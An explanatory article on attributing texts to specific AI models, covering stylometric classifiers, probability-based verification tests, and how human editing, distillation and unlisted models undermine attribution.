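# Attributing outputs to specific AI models when humans edit and blend them

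## What it means to say which model produced an output

Model attribution means working out which artificial intelligence (AI) model produced a text, image or other output. It grew out of authorship attribution, the study of who wrote an anonymous or disputed text. In their survey *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs*, Huang, Chen and Shu (2024) link model attribution to accountability, because the legal and ethical questions raised by a harmful, misleading or illegal text can't be pursued further until someone establishes which large language model (LLM) produced it.

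Attribution would be simpler if people published exactly what a model gave them, but they often use models to rework existing text. In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified 175,274 prompts typed into Microsoft's M365 Copilot Chat during one week of February 2026, and almost a quarter were requests to edit text. David Deming, co-author of a large study of ChatGPT use, reported in the newsletter forklightning in 2025 that more than half of all writing messages asked for editing, critique or translation of the user's own text. A finished document may therefore contain the work of a person and one or more models, with no visible sign of who did what.

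### Where the signals come from

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. After "The council regrets the", one model might give "delay" a probability of 12% and "inconvenience" 9%, while another might reverse those figures. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens gives the probability of the whole text, which is why *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (2025) can treat a model as a single probability distribution over all possible token sequences. One word provides almost no evidence of which model wrote a text, since nearly any model could have produced it, but over several hundred tokens the small differences in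 probability add up to a pattern.

Some image generators, called diffusion models, start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step, guided by the prompt, until a picture is left. Others sample image tokens one after another, much as a language model samples words. In many designs, the result is a compressed code that another network, the decoder, expands into pixels. This expansion can leave faint patterns that differ between generators. Developers can also add a watermark by biasing the sampling or the noise in a way that a detector can later find.

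Editing happens after the model generates its output. A person who changes a word replaces a sampled word with one they chose, and a program that resizes an image recalculates its pixels.

### Detection, attribution and verification

Detection means deciding whether a human or an AI made an output. Attribution means identifying which model made it. Verification means testing whether a particular model produced the output, or whether a service runs the model its operator advertises.

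Researchers use "attribution" inconsistently. Huang and colleagues treat detection as one of four problems within authorship attribution. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* compares a set of samples with one target model and calls that attribution, though it is closer to verification. A headline figure for "attribution" means little unless the reader knows which of these tasks the experiment tested.

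The tasks also need different evidence. Detection relies on what AI texts have in common, so a good detector may be unable to tell models apart. Attribution depends on the differences between models. Verification needs close knowledge of one model and some idea of how rare its characteristic patterns are elsewhere. If the suspected source is a running service, the tester can also send it new prompts, whereas someone with a single published statement cannot get more of it. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) considers a customer who distrusts a service, sends it fixed, harmless prompts and studies the distribution of the replies.

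### Which candidates, and how exact a name

Attribution is a closed-set problem when the true source is always among the candidates, and an open-set problem when it may be missing. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) states, for human authors, that an open-set method must be able to detect when the source is missing. A closed-set classifier with eight models on its list returns one of those eight names for every text, including a text by a ninth model or by a person. Most earlier work on model attribution is closed-set, as Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues note in *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026). In real disputes, the true source is seldom guaranteed to be on the list, partly because anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its parameters) and retrain it in private. An open-set method therefore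 needs to be able to abstain, which means returning no name when the evidence is too weak.

Removing the list of candidates does not stop LLMs from favouring familiar names when they guess which model wrote a text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave five LLMs one text at a time and asked them to name the model behind it, without a list. The LLMs usually attributed texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, to Anthropic's Claude.

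The word "model" is imprecise. Desai and colleagues scored each answer at three levels: the lab (Anthropic, say), the family (Claude Opus) and the exact version (Claude Opus 5.5). The choice of level matters because their best detector identified the right lab for 60% of texts but the exact version for only 11%.

Some models are copies or near-copies of others. Modarres and colleagues compared models from different families, models within one family, "student" models with their "teachers", and fine-tuned copies with their common base. Developers train a student to imitate its teacher, a process called distillation. The fine-tuned copies were made with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. A student can inherit its teacher's style, so a test may correctly detect a text's link to the teacher and still misidentify the model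 that produced it.

Finally, an output can be attributed to the deployed service, which combines a model with its operator's instructions, filters and settings. An operator can change the model behind a service without changing the service's name.

How specific the model name must be depends on who needs it. A journalist looking for a comment may need only the lab, while an engineer tracing a fault needs the version. If the text came from a private fine-tune of an open-weight model, the name of the base model identifies a company that may have had no part in producing the text.

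### How people and models mix their work

*Unibuc* (2026), an entry in the 2025 PAN competition on detecting AI text, uses six classes of document: text written entirely by a person, human text continued by a model, human drafts polished by a model, model drafts disguised by "humanizing", model drafts edited by a person, and documents that interleave human and AI sections with no clear boundary.

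*Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection* (2026) distinguishes documents in which human and AI sentences sit side by side from documents in which one party has reworked the other's text. In the first kind, each sentence still has one author, and the difficulty is finding where the author changes. In a reworked document, a single sentence can contain contributions from both. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) gives an example in which a reviewer praised an "interesting analysis of the conditions which enable generation" of realistic textures, and a model polished this into a "thorough and insightful analysis of the conditions required for generating" them. The opinion is still the reviewer's, but Pangram, a commercial detector, classified the original as human and the polished version as AI.

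How much AI editing it takes to change a text's label from human to AI depends partly on definition. Desai and colleagues counted any human text that had passed through an LLM as AI prose, even in a dataset where the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram's makers label an edited text human if the editing falls below a threshold.

*Beyond the Final Actor* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two roles in reworked text. The creator supplies the first version, including its content and the order of its argument, and the editor changes the wording. Either can be a human or a model. *D2C-Routing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates content origin from expression origin, which yields four combinations: human content in human words, human content in AI words, AI content in human words, and AI content in AI words. Li and colleagues keep the two mixed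 cases apart because academic policies often allow polishing without disclosure but often prohibit humanizing a model's text to get it past a detector. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) found that AI editing does not simply leave a fainter version of the pattern that AI generation leaves.

Several models can also work on the same text in turn. *CoCoNUTS* (2025), a paper on detecting AI peer reviews, includes reviews that one model generated and another paraphrased. The correct label for detection is still "AI", but either model could be the right answer for attribution.

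Actual co-writing is messier than any of these schemes. In *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) had 99 people write in an editor that logged both their changes and an LLM's. The texts averaged 459 words. About 51% of the tokens came from the AI, and authorship switched between human and AI about 23 times per text, or roughly once every 20 words. In *Product vs. Process* (2025), students learning English as a foreign language kept much more of the AI's draft. Their 39 compositions were 84% AI text on average, and the median composition had the student's own words in only five places.

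### One statement, two models and a press officer

Suppose model A drafts a 400-word public statement. A press officer rewrites a third of it, about 133 words, including the paragraph on costs. The officer then asks model B to polish the whole text, and B replaces one word in five throughout. Of the final 400 words, about 213 come from A, 107 from the officer and 80 from B.

Model A is the source by word count, with 53% of the words, but B is the source by order of work, since every sentence has passed through B and B's typical wording now appears throughout the text. If the complaint is about a false figure in the paragraph on costs, and the officer typed that figure, neither model is the source that matters.

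In *A Ship of Theseus*, Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023) consider a similar question, whether a paraphrased text keeps its original author. They found that researchers make incompatible assumptions. Studies of how to fool detectors assume that it does, while studies that use LLMs to generate AI text assume that the paraphrasing model becomes the author. Tripto and colleagues argue that the answer should depend on the purpose. Where content matters most, as in plagiarism and copyright, authorship should stay with whoever supplied the content. Where style matters most, as in detecting AI text, substantial paraphrasing should make the paraphraser the author. They also allow for shared credit if society comes to regard LLMs as ordinary writing tools. On this view, the content of the statement belongs to A and the officer, but its style belongs to B only if changing one word in five counts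 as substantial, which people could reasonably dispute.

Dycke and colleagues instead start from a record of the text's origins, which they call its genesis. It labels each token as human, AI or mixed in origin and includes the prompts behind the AI's contributions. A separate rule then classifies the text based on its genesis. One such rule classes a document as AI when its share of AI tokens reaches a chosen threshold. If each word of the statement counts as one token, and B's changes to the officer's words count as mixed, about 267 of the 400 tokens are AI, or 67%. The same history therefore makes the statement an AI text at a threshold of 50% and a human text at 70%.

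Neither verdict mentions A or B, because the three labels don't identify particular models. To support attribution, a genesis would have to log which model supplied each token, and in ordinary writing nobody keeps such a log. The log would also allow a better kind of answer that gives each contributor's role, such as "A created about two-thirds of the statement, the officer rewrote the rest, and B edited all of it."

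### Measuring how often a method is right

Suppose someone builds a test for model A that gives each text a score from 0 to 1. A higher score means that A is more likely to be the source. The table shows invented results for ten texts of known origin.

| True source | Scores of five texts | Texts above 0.55 | Texts above 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60, 0.40 | 4 | 2 |
| Anyone else | 0.80, 0.50, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 1 | 0 |

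Accuracy is the share of correct answers. With the cut-off at 0.55, the test is right about four of A's texts and four of the others, so its accuracy is 80%. This should be compared with chance, which is 50% here. Chance is only 12.5% with eight equally common candidates, as in the cross-family comparison by Modarres and colleagues, so 60% accuracy would be strong there but poor with two candidates. An open set has no fixed chance level, because nobody knows how many candidates there are.

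The false positive rate is the share of texts from other sources that the test wrongly assigns to A. At the 0.55 cut-off it is one in five, or 20%. In detection, a false positive means accusing a human writer of using AI, which Desai and colleagues consider far worse than missing an AI text. In attribution, it means blaming one model for another source's work (false attribution). Raising the cut-off to 0.85 brings the rate in the table to zero, but the test then catches only two of A's five texts. Researchers often report this trade-off as the true positive rate (the share of A's texts that the test catches) at a false positive rate of 1%. Measuring a rate that low takes at least hundreds of texts from other sources.

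AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) covers all cut-offs at once. It is the probability that a randomly chosen text by A scores higher than a randomly chosen text from elsewhere. The table contains 25 pairs of one text by A and one from elsewhere, and A's text scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 0.84. A test that does no better than chance would get 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1. Li and colleagues report AUROC alongside the true positive rate at 1%. Both are useful because the invented test has a respectable AUROC, yet it misses three of A's five texts when the cut-off allows no false positives.

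All of these measures require a correct answer for each text, and when a text has been edited, researchers must choose which author counts as correct. Tripto and colleagues tested their classifiers on texts that ChatGPT had paraphrased once. Their best classifier's score fell by an average of 57% when the original author counted as the correct answer, and by 7% when ChatGPT did.

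## How writing style reveals the model behind an unedited text

How much of a model's style survives editing depends first on how distinctive that style is in unedited text. Stylometry, the measurement of writing style, is much older than language models. In 1963 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used the frequencies of small words such as "upon" to attribute disputed essays in *The Federalist Papers* to James Madison rather than Alexander Hamilton. They had only the essays the two men left behind, whereas anyone with access to a language model can generate thousands of samples.

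### From answers to features

The researcher picks the candidate models, gives them all the same prompts and collects the answers. With different prompts, one model might write only recipes and another only legal advice, and a classifier could separate them by the word "flour" without learning anything about style.

Software then converts each answer into a list of numbers, called features. Huang and colleagues group stylometric features into lexical (which words appear and how often), syntactic (grammar and sentence structure), semantic (meaning), structural (layout) and content-specific (a field's vocabulary). Function words such as "the", "of" and "to" are useful because nearly every text contains them, whatever its topic.

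Modarres and colleagues combine several kinds of stylistic features. They count words, sentences and paragraphs, and measure how much sentence length varies and how often phrases repeat. They also label each word with its part of speech and count sequences of one to three labels, which can reveal habits such as putting two adjectives before a noun, regardless of the specific words. Counts of three- to five-character sequences capture word endings and other fragments. They also use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, with similar texts getting similar lists. The individual numbers have no plain meaning, and Huang and colleagues note that such methods often give up explainability for accuracy.

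Raw word counts have a weakness, which is that the commonest words swamp the rest. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) corrects for this by multiplying two numbers. Term frequency is the word's share of the text. Inverse document frequency is ln(N/n), where N is the number of texts in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. Suppose the collection holds only two texts:

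- Text A: "Certainly, the plan cuts costs."
- Text B: "Based on the report, the plan cuts costs."

"Certainly" is one of A's five words, and only one of the two texts contains it, so its weight in A is 1/5 × ln(2/1), or 0.14. "Based" is one of B's eight words, so its weight in B is 0.09. "The" makes up a fifth of A and a quarter of B, but its weight is zero in both because both texts contain it and ln(2/2) is zero. The only words with nonzero weight are "certainly" in A and "based", "on" and "report" in B.

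Giving "the" no weight discards evidence of style, since models differ in how often they use it. Many programs therefore add 1 to the logarithm, which gives "the" a weight of 0.20 in A and 0.25 in B, and "certainly" a weight of 0.34.

### Training and testing the classifier

Logistic regression is one of the simplest classifiers. During training, it learns a coefficient for each feature and candidate model. The coefficient is positive if the feature is evidence for that model and negative if it is evidence against it. To classify a new text, the program multiplies each feature's value by its coefficient, adds up the results for each candidate and converts the totals into probabilities. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar method, ridge regression, with TF-IDF weights, punctuation frequencies and message lengths to identify the models behind chatbots.

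The test has to use texts left out of training. Modarres and colleagues also build their TF-IDF vocabulary from the training texts alone, because information leaking from the test texts into the features can inflate the score.

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, ran this experiment on a large scale. They collected 11,000 answers from each of five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They used 10,000 from each model for training and 1,000 for testing. Logistic regression on TF-IDF weights for single words and word pairs identified the right model for 85.5% of texts, compared with 20% for random guessing. LLM2Vec, a neural network that computes embeddings, reached 97.1% after further training on the same task. When choosing between only two models, it was right for at least 97.2% of texts.

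Neural networks don't always outperform simpler methods. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) compared word counts, TF-IDF and embeddings on reviews by people and more recent models, and all three reached about 87%. The most common errors included confusing GPT 5.2 with GPT 5.2 pro and mistaking Gemini 3 Pro's reviews for human ones.

The classifier that Sun and colleagues trained reached about 50% accuracy from the first token alone, partly because the models favoured different opening words. Accuracy levelled off at around 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words. By that measure, a 400-word public statement would be long enough if nobody had edited it.

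Sun and colleagues also tested four small open-weight models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Accuracy was 96.3%. It was still 93.0% when the prompts asked for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, and 91.4% when they asked for plain text. A classifier trained on answers to one collection of prompts correctly attributed at least 88.3% of the answers to another.

Models from the same family were much harder to tell apart. Given text from four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, the classifier identified the correct size 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

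### Which parts of a text carry the signal

To find out what the classifier relied on, Sun and colleagues altered the texts in different ways and repeated the experiment. In the table, "chat" means the five chat models, "instruct" means the four small open-weight models, and "base" means those four before their developers trained them to follow instructions. Guessing would give 20% accuracy in the first column and 25% in the other two.

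| What remained of the text | Chat | Instruct | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% | 93.8% | 75.4% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% | 38.6% | 38.9% |
| Markdown formatting only | 73.1% | 77.7% | 38.5% |
| Paraphrase | 91.4% | 92.2% | 71.7% |
| Chinese translation | 91.8% | 92.7% | 74.0% |
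| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% | 57.5% | 44.7% |

Shuffling the words destroys grammar and argument but keeps the vocabulary, and accuracy on the chat models was still 88.9%, so word choice alone provided most of the signal. GPT-4o favoured "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on" and used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less than the other models. Shuffling the letters removes the words too, and accuracy dropped to 39.1%. Sun and colleagues describe this as close to chance, though it is almost twice the 20% expected from guessing. Neither kind of shuffling changes the length of a text, which may explain some of the accuracy above chance.

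Chat models use typed symbols called Markdown to format bold text, headings, lists and code. In one test, Sun and colleagues kept these symbols and replaced all the other text with "xxx". The classifier still identified the right chat model 73.1% of the time. Claude, for example, often wrote answers without bold text or headings. Copying an answer into an email or a web form can strip the formatting, but this may not matter much, because the classifier was 95.1% accurate on words alone.

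Sun and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o mini, paraphrase every answer, translate it into Chinese or summarise it in a paragraph, and then trained new classifiers on the rewritten texts. The 91.4% for paraphrases therefore comes from a classifier trained on thousands of paraphrases by the same rewriter, each labelled with the name of the model that wrote the original answer. The result shows that the paraphrases retained information about their source, but not that a classifier trained on original answers would still work on paraphrased ones, which is a harder test.

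Sun and colleagues conclude from these results that meaning matters more than exact word choice. The translation result partly supports this, because accuracy was 91.8% on Chinese texts that contain almost none of the original English words. But a translation also keeps the order of the points, the amount of detail and often the layout, which a one-paragraph summary largely discards. Accuracy was nearly as high on the shuffled texts, which kept the words but lost most of the meaning. The most likely explanation is that the information that identifies the model is present in several forms, so removing one of them lowers accuracy only somewhat if the classifier can be retrained on what is left.

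Researchers have found similar patterns in code. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) cites a classifier by Bisztray and colleagues that identified with 95.4% accuracy which of five LLMs had written a program.

### Why models write differently, and why they converge

Sun and colleagues point out that language models share an architecture, a training objective (predicting the next token) and much of their training data. Much of the difference in style appears to come from post-training, in which developers train a base model further to follow instructions. A classifier could tell Qwen2.5 7B's base version from its post-trained version 96.8% of the time. Accuracy in telling different developers' models apart was also higher for post-trained versions (96.3%) than for base models (87.3%). That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, because the base models continued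 web text while the others answered chat prompts.

Changing the method for sampling tokens had little effect. When one model answered with different sampling methods, a classifier could tell two methods apart at most 59.6% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

Sun and colleagues also deliberately created a difference in style. They trained one copy of the Qwen2.5 7B base model on answers written by Llama and another on answers written by Gemma. A classifier could then tell the two copies' answers apart 98.9% of the time.

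Training two different models on the same text can make them harder to tell apart. Sun and colleagues took the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which come from different companies, and trained both on the same ChatGPT-generated dialogues. Accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Synthetic data (text that a model generated for use in training) can carry a style from one company's model to another's. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who's Behind the Text?* on six public models whose makers had disclosed distilling them from GPT, Claude or Gemini. A classifier trained only on those three families assigned between 63.3% and 93.6% of each model's texts to the correct family. It assigned two models distilled from GPT to GPT even though they were built on different base models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

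Moonshot's Kimi seems to have changed in a similar way between versions. The best LLM that Desai and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5.2, named Moonshot for 93% of texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of texts by Kimi K2.6. It named Moonshot for none of the texts by Kimi K3, the July 2026 model, which usually passed for Claude's. These results are consistent with Anthropic's accusation that Moonshot distilled Claude.

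The LLMs may also have named Claude because they tend to guess familiar names. Desai and colleagues think this explains most of the cases where the LLMs attributed an open model's text to Claude, because the LLMs mentioned few of Claude's distinctive traits when explaining those answers. Kimi K3 is an exception, since the LLMs cited the same dry wit for it as for Claude, and a separate stylometric analysis found the same shift. Still, a resemblance in style can't establish how a company trained its model.

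### New versions and long conversations

Developers repeat post-training for each new version, so a classifier can go out of date. Ko and colleagues measured this with texts of 90 to 220 words from four versions each of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. They trained classifiers on about 30,000 texts per family, all from the family's oldest version, and tested how often they named the right family. Sun and colleagues' method was right for 99.56% of texts when the model versions and kinds of text were the same as in training. Its accuracy fell to 95.04% on new kinds of text (patents and answers to technical questions), 71.98% on newer versions, and 65.27% when both changed.

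The drop on new kinds of text may be larger on other benchmarks. On OpenTuringBench, the same method's score fell from 89.90% to 41.11% when the domain changed.

Ko and colleagues' method, ATLAS, lost less accuracy. It adapts a separate copy of a language model to each family's writing, instead of training one classifier to separate the families. It then picks the family whose copy gives the text's tokens the highest probabilities, limiting how much any one token can count. It identified the correct family for 84.30% of texts by newer versions, and for 74.27% when the kind of text changed as well.

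Descriptions of a model's style go out of date too. Sun and colleagues, using an LLM as judge, characterised ChatGPT as detailed and descriptive and Claude as concise and direct. In the explanations that Desai and colleagues collected in 2026, GPT hedges its claims, relies on aphorisms and omits the comma before "and" in a list. Claude treats opposing views charitably, ends quietly and puts spaces around its dashes. Gemini overuses adjectives and clichés, and its news articles contain invented sources. Some of the contrast may come from genre, since the two studies used different kinds of text. But someone who still looked for "certainly" as a sign of ChatGPT would be relying on a habit of GPT-4o.

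Exact versions are especially hard for an LLM to identify from memory. Claude Fable 5.2 named the exact model for 64% of texts by three models released before mid-2025. For texts by models released in 2026, it did so for only one of 1,792, and usually named an older model from the same lab instead. A classifier can do better if its makers have samples from the new version to train it on.

Even within one version, a model's style depends on what it has just read. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) trained classifiers on 11 current models and then had one model take over a conversation that another had started. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash continued its own conversations, the neural classifier recognised 97% of its replies as not Claude Sonnet 5.5's, at a cut-off meant to reject 5% of Sonnet's own. When DeepSeek took over after four turns by Sonnet, the figure fell to 72%. For Claude Haiku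 5.5, a smaller model from the same company as Sonnet, it fell from 87% to 54%.

Tian traced the effect to imitation. When a third model's style replaced Claude's in the earlier turns and the content stayed the same, DeepSeek's new replies moved towards the third model's style. DeepSeek was not simply copying phrases, since only 1.3% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the earlier turns. An unedited reply can evidently resemble another model's writing, though the size of the effect depends on the pair of models. With GPT-6.1 Sol in Claude's place, recognition of DeepSeek fell only from 98% to 92%.

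### Models missing from the list

Sun and colleagues also tested which model a closed-set classifier picks when the true source isn't one of its options. They added Microsoft's Phi-4 to the five chat models. For each of the six, they trained a classifier on the other five and gave it the omitted model's texts. The classifier trained without Grok assigned 82.8% of Grok's texts to ChatGPT, and the one trained without DeepSeek assigned 76.0% of DeepSeek's texts to Phi-4. Someone who read these answers as attributions would blame the wrong company, and the answers' consistency would look like evidence.

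Results for Kimi K2.6 show how much attribution depends on which names are available. Ko and colleagues' classifier, which could choose only Claude, GPT or Gemini, assigned 85.2% of Kimi's texts to Claude. Claude Fable 5.2, which could give any name, correctly named Kimi's developer, Moonshot, for 77%. Kimi's texts evidently resembled Claude's more than GPT's or Gemini's, but they also had distinctive features that the classifier couldn't use because Kimi wasn't an option.

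A classifier can abstain when no candidate fits well. Ko and colleagues measured how often their original, unadapted model predicted a text at least as well as all three of their adapted models. A rule that abstains in those cases would have withheld a name for 68.2% and 74.6% of texts by two models with no reported link to GPT, Claude or Gemini, but for at most 0.4% of texts by seven widely used models from DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot. The rule therefore fails for models that are not candidates but write like one, whose texts are the most likely to be misattributed.

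Allowing any name as an answer doesn't solve this problem either. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right lab for 99.8% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for only 35.1% of texts by models from the other eight labs. It attributed many of the texts it got wrong to the best-known labs, so it was right only 51% of the time when it named Anthropic and 39% when it named OpenAI. Those two percentages depend on the mix of texts in the test, where 21 of the 34 models came from the other eight labs.

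## Checking a text or a running service against one named model

Style classifiers go wrong when the true source isn't among their candidates. Verification only tests for one named model, such as a banned model suspected of writing an essay, and the tester can use that model in the test. To check a text, the tester computes the probability the model assigns to each word. To check a service, the tester sends it questions and compares its answers with the model's own.

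### Scoring a text with the model's own probabilities

The surprisal of a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave it. A token with a probability of 50% has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with a probability of 1% has a surprisal of 4.6. Log-perplexity is the average surprisal of a text's N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [ln p(token 1) + ln p(token 2) + … + ln p(token N)]

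A low log-perplexity means that the model predicted the text well. That alone doesn't identify the author, because a recipe is more predictable than a poem whoever wrote it. The tester also needs to know what value to expect if the model wrote the text. This is the model's entropy, the average surprisal of tokens drawn from its own probabilities. If another source chose the tokens, the expected value is the cross-entropy, the average surprisal of that source's tokens under the model's probabilities.

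Suppose only two words can follow "The council regrets the", and model A gives "delay" 80% and "inconvenience" 20%. Its entropy is 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61, or 0.50. If model B reverses the percentages, the cross-entropy of B's text under A is 0.2 × 0.22 + 0.8 × 1.61, or 1.33. Over many positions like this one, the log-perplexity under A would be close to 0.50 for A's texts and 1.33 for B's.

Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, turned this into a test. It computes a text's log-perplexity under A and A's average entropy over the same text, and attributes the text to A if the two differ by no more than a chosen tolerance. The default assumption is that A did not write the text. The test needs no information about the alternative source, which can be a person or an unlisted model.

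Each token changes the probabilities of the next, so the usual theorems about averages of independent draws don't apply. Radvand and colleagues instead subtract the expected surprisal, given the preceding text, from each token's actual surprisal. These differences average zero regardless of the preceding text, and a sum of such differences (a martingale) rarely strays far from zero. They use this to prove that the probabilities of a false attribution and of a miss both fall exponentially as the text gets longer. If the effective separation between A and the alternative is 1, about 506 tokens are enough to keep each probability at or below 1%, and about 726 are enough for 0.1%. Halving the tolerance makes the test stricter, but the same guarantee against misses then requires about four times as much text.

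The guarantee against false attribution covers only sources whose cross-entropy differs from A's entropy by some minimum amount. Some sources write differently from A but fail this condition. If A assigns two words a probability of 50% each, both have a surprisal of 0.69, and a writer who always picks the first gets the same score as A.

Close relatives of A are hard to distinguish from it with any test. In the simplified case of two models that draw every token independently from fixed probabilities, Radvand and colleagues prove that the two error rates must add up to at least ½e^(−ND). Here N is the number of tokens and D is the divergence between the models, meaning the cross-entropy minus the entropy of the model that wrote the text. In the council example, D is 0.83. If a light fine-tune differed from its base by a D of only 0.001, the two error rates on a 300-token text would add up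 to at least 37%.

### Results on unedited text

In one experiment, Radvand and colleagues used four open-weight models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Falcon 7B and Qwen 32B. They sampled 500 BBC news articles and 500 Wikipedia passages, gave each model the first 30 tokens of every text, and had it write a 300-token version. Because they had the probabilities of all four models, they could use a simpler rule that attributed each text to the model under which its log-perplexity was lowest.

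The rate of false attribution was never above 2%. In six of the eight combinations of model and dataset, the rule missed at most 4% of a model's texts. The other two combinations both involved Llama 3, where the rule missed 14% of news texts and 10% of Wikipedia texts. Radvand and colleagues attribute this to Llama 3's resemblance to Llama 2, from the same family. The resemblance can't be the whole explanation. The rule missed no news texts by the other three models, so every false attribution on news involved a text by Llama 3, and the false positive rate was the same for Falcon as for Llama 2.

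This was a closed-set experiment. Radvand and colleagues tested the open-set version, where the question is only whether A wrote the text, with human writing as the alternative. With false positives held to 1%, the test correctly identified between 72% and 100% of the texts by three models. The lowest figure was for Qwen 32B on Wikipedia passages, where the facts leave less room for a person and a model to write differently. In most settings, performance levelled off at 30 to 150 tokens, well below the lengths that the proofs require. But attribution is harder when the alternative is a similar model that isn't on anyone's list, rather than a person.

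### What editing does to the score

Radvand and colleagues also measured the effect of edits, using RAID, a public benchmark with almost six million texts by 11 models. They assumed no access to the models that wrote the texts and scored every text with one small substitute, a Falcon model with about a billion parameters. Their figures therefore measure only detection, meaning how often the method recognised a text as AI at a cut-off that wrongly flagged 5% of human texts.

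| Edit | AI texts caught |
|---|---|
| None | 82.5% |
| Extra paragraph breaks | 81.1% |
| British and American spellings swapped | 80.6% |
| Misspellings | 79.8% |
| Digits changed | 74.8% |
| Articles deleted | 74.4% |
| Paraphrase by another model | 74.2% |
| Capital and small initials swapped | 72.5% |
| Extra spaces | 60.8% |
| Synonyms | 48.6% |

A program can remove extra spaces before scoring, so the most damaging edit that remains is replacing words with synonyms. The result for paraphrases is weak evidence about attribution because the paraphraser was a language model, so its output would still look like AI text even if every trace of the original model were gone.

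A simple calculation gives a better idea of what human words do to a test for one named model. Suppose A's entropy is 2.0, the cross-entropy of human writing under A is 3.2, and the test attributes a text to A if its log-perplexity is at most 2.3. If a share h of the tokens is human, the expected log-perplexity is

2.0 × (1 − h) + 3.2 × h = 2.0 + 1.2h

This reaches the threshold of 2.3 when h is 0.25, meaning that about 25% of the text is human. The numbers are illustrative, and the threshold would differ for another model or kind of writing. In the earlier example of a public statement, the press officer rewrote a third of model A's draft. The edited draft has an expected score of 2.4, so the test would no longer attribute it to A, even before model B polished it.

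More text makes the test more likely to miss an edited statement, because if the share of human words stays the same, the log-perplexity tends to get closer to 2.4 as the statement gets longer. The exponential guarantee applies only to texts that A wrote in full. A tester could raise the threshold to 2.5 and accept texts that are up to 42% human, but the test would then also accept unedited texts by any other model whose cross-entropy under A is below 2.5.

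The calculation also leaves out how an edit changes the context of later tokens. In an example from Radvand and colleagues, a model continues "The sun also" with "rises" 88% of the time, because of Hemingway's novel *The Sun Also Rises*, but continues "The sun is" with "rises" only 0.1% of the time. If an editor changes "also" to "is" and keeps "rises", the surprisal of "rises" jumps from 0.13 to 6.9, although the model chose that word itself. Edits like this would push a text over the threshold with fewer human tokens than calculated. The entropy also changes, because the model's probabilities at each position depend on the edited words before it.

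The way later words depend on earlier ones can also be useful evidence. In *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) scored each token twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only a short window of recent tokens. They measured whether the longer context raised the token's probability by more or less than expected under the scoring model. On a set of original and edited passages, the resulting score separated human drafts from AI drafts with an AUROC of 0.89, but it separated passages by who had supplied the final wording with an AUROC of only 0.66. Some trace of who wrote the draft evidently survived editing, but it was a trace of AI in general, and Tang and colleagues did not use it to name a model.

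### Unknown prompts and hidden probabilities

A model's probabilities depend on the prompt as well as the text so far, but someone checking a published text seldom has the prompt. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) calls this the capybara problem. Asked for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, a model will naturally use both words. Without the prompt, a sentence containing both looks very improbable, so a detector that relies on perplexity labels it as human-written. Such a detector can also mistake human writing for a model's, since "4, 5, 6" is highly predictable after "1, 2, 3" even when a person typed it.

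*The Impact of Prompts on Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Text* (2024) found that giving detectors the original prompt raised the AUROC of every one tested by at least 0.1. In the experiments by Radvand and colleagues with accessible models, the scored text included the 30-token opening that served as the prompt, so their results don't reflect the difficulty of working without it. For the press statement, a full reconstruction of the context would need the officer's instructions to A, any earlier turns of that conversation, and the draft that the officer pasted into B.

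Some companies also hide their models' probabilities. Radvand and colleagues note that OpenAI and Cohere provide these probabilities through some of their programming interfaces (APIs), and Google provides them for some Gemini models, but Anthropic's API for Claude does not. Their workaround is to give the model the text up to each position, sample the next token many times, and use the observed frequencies as estimates.

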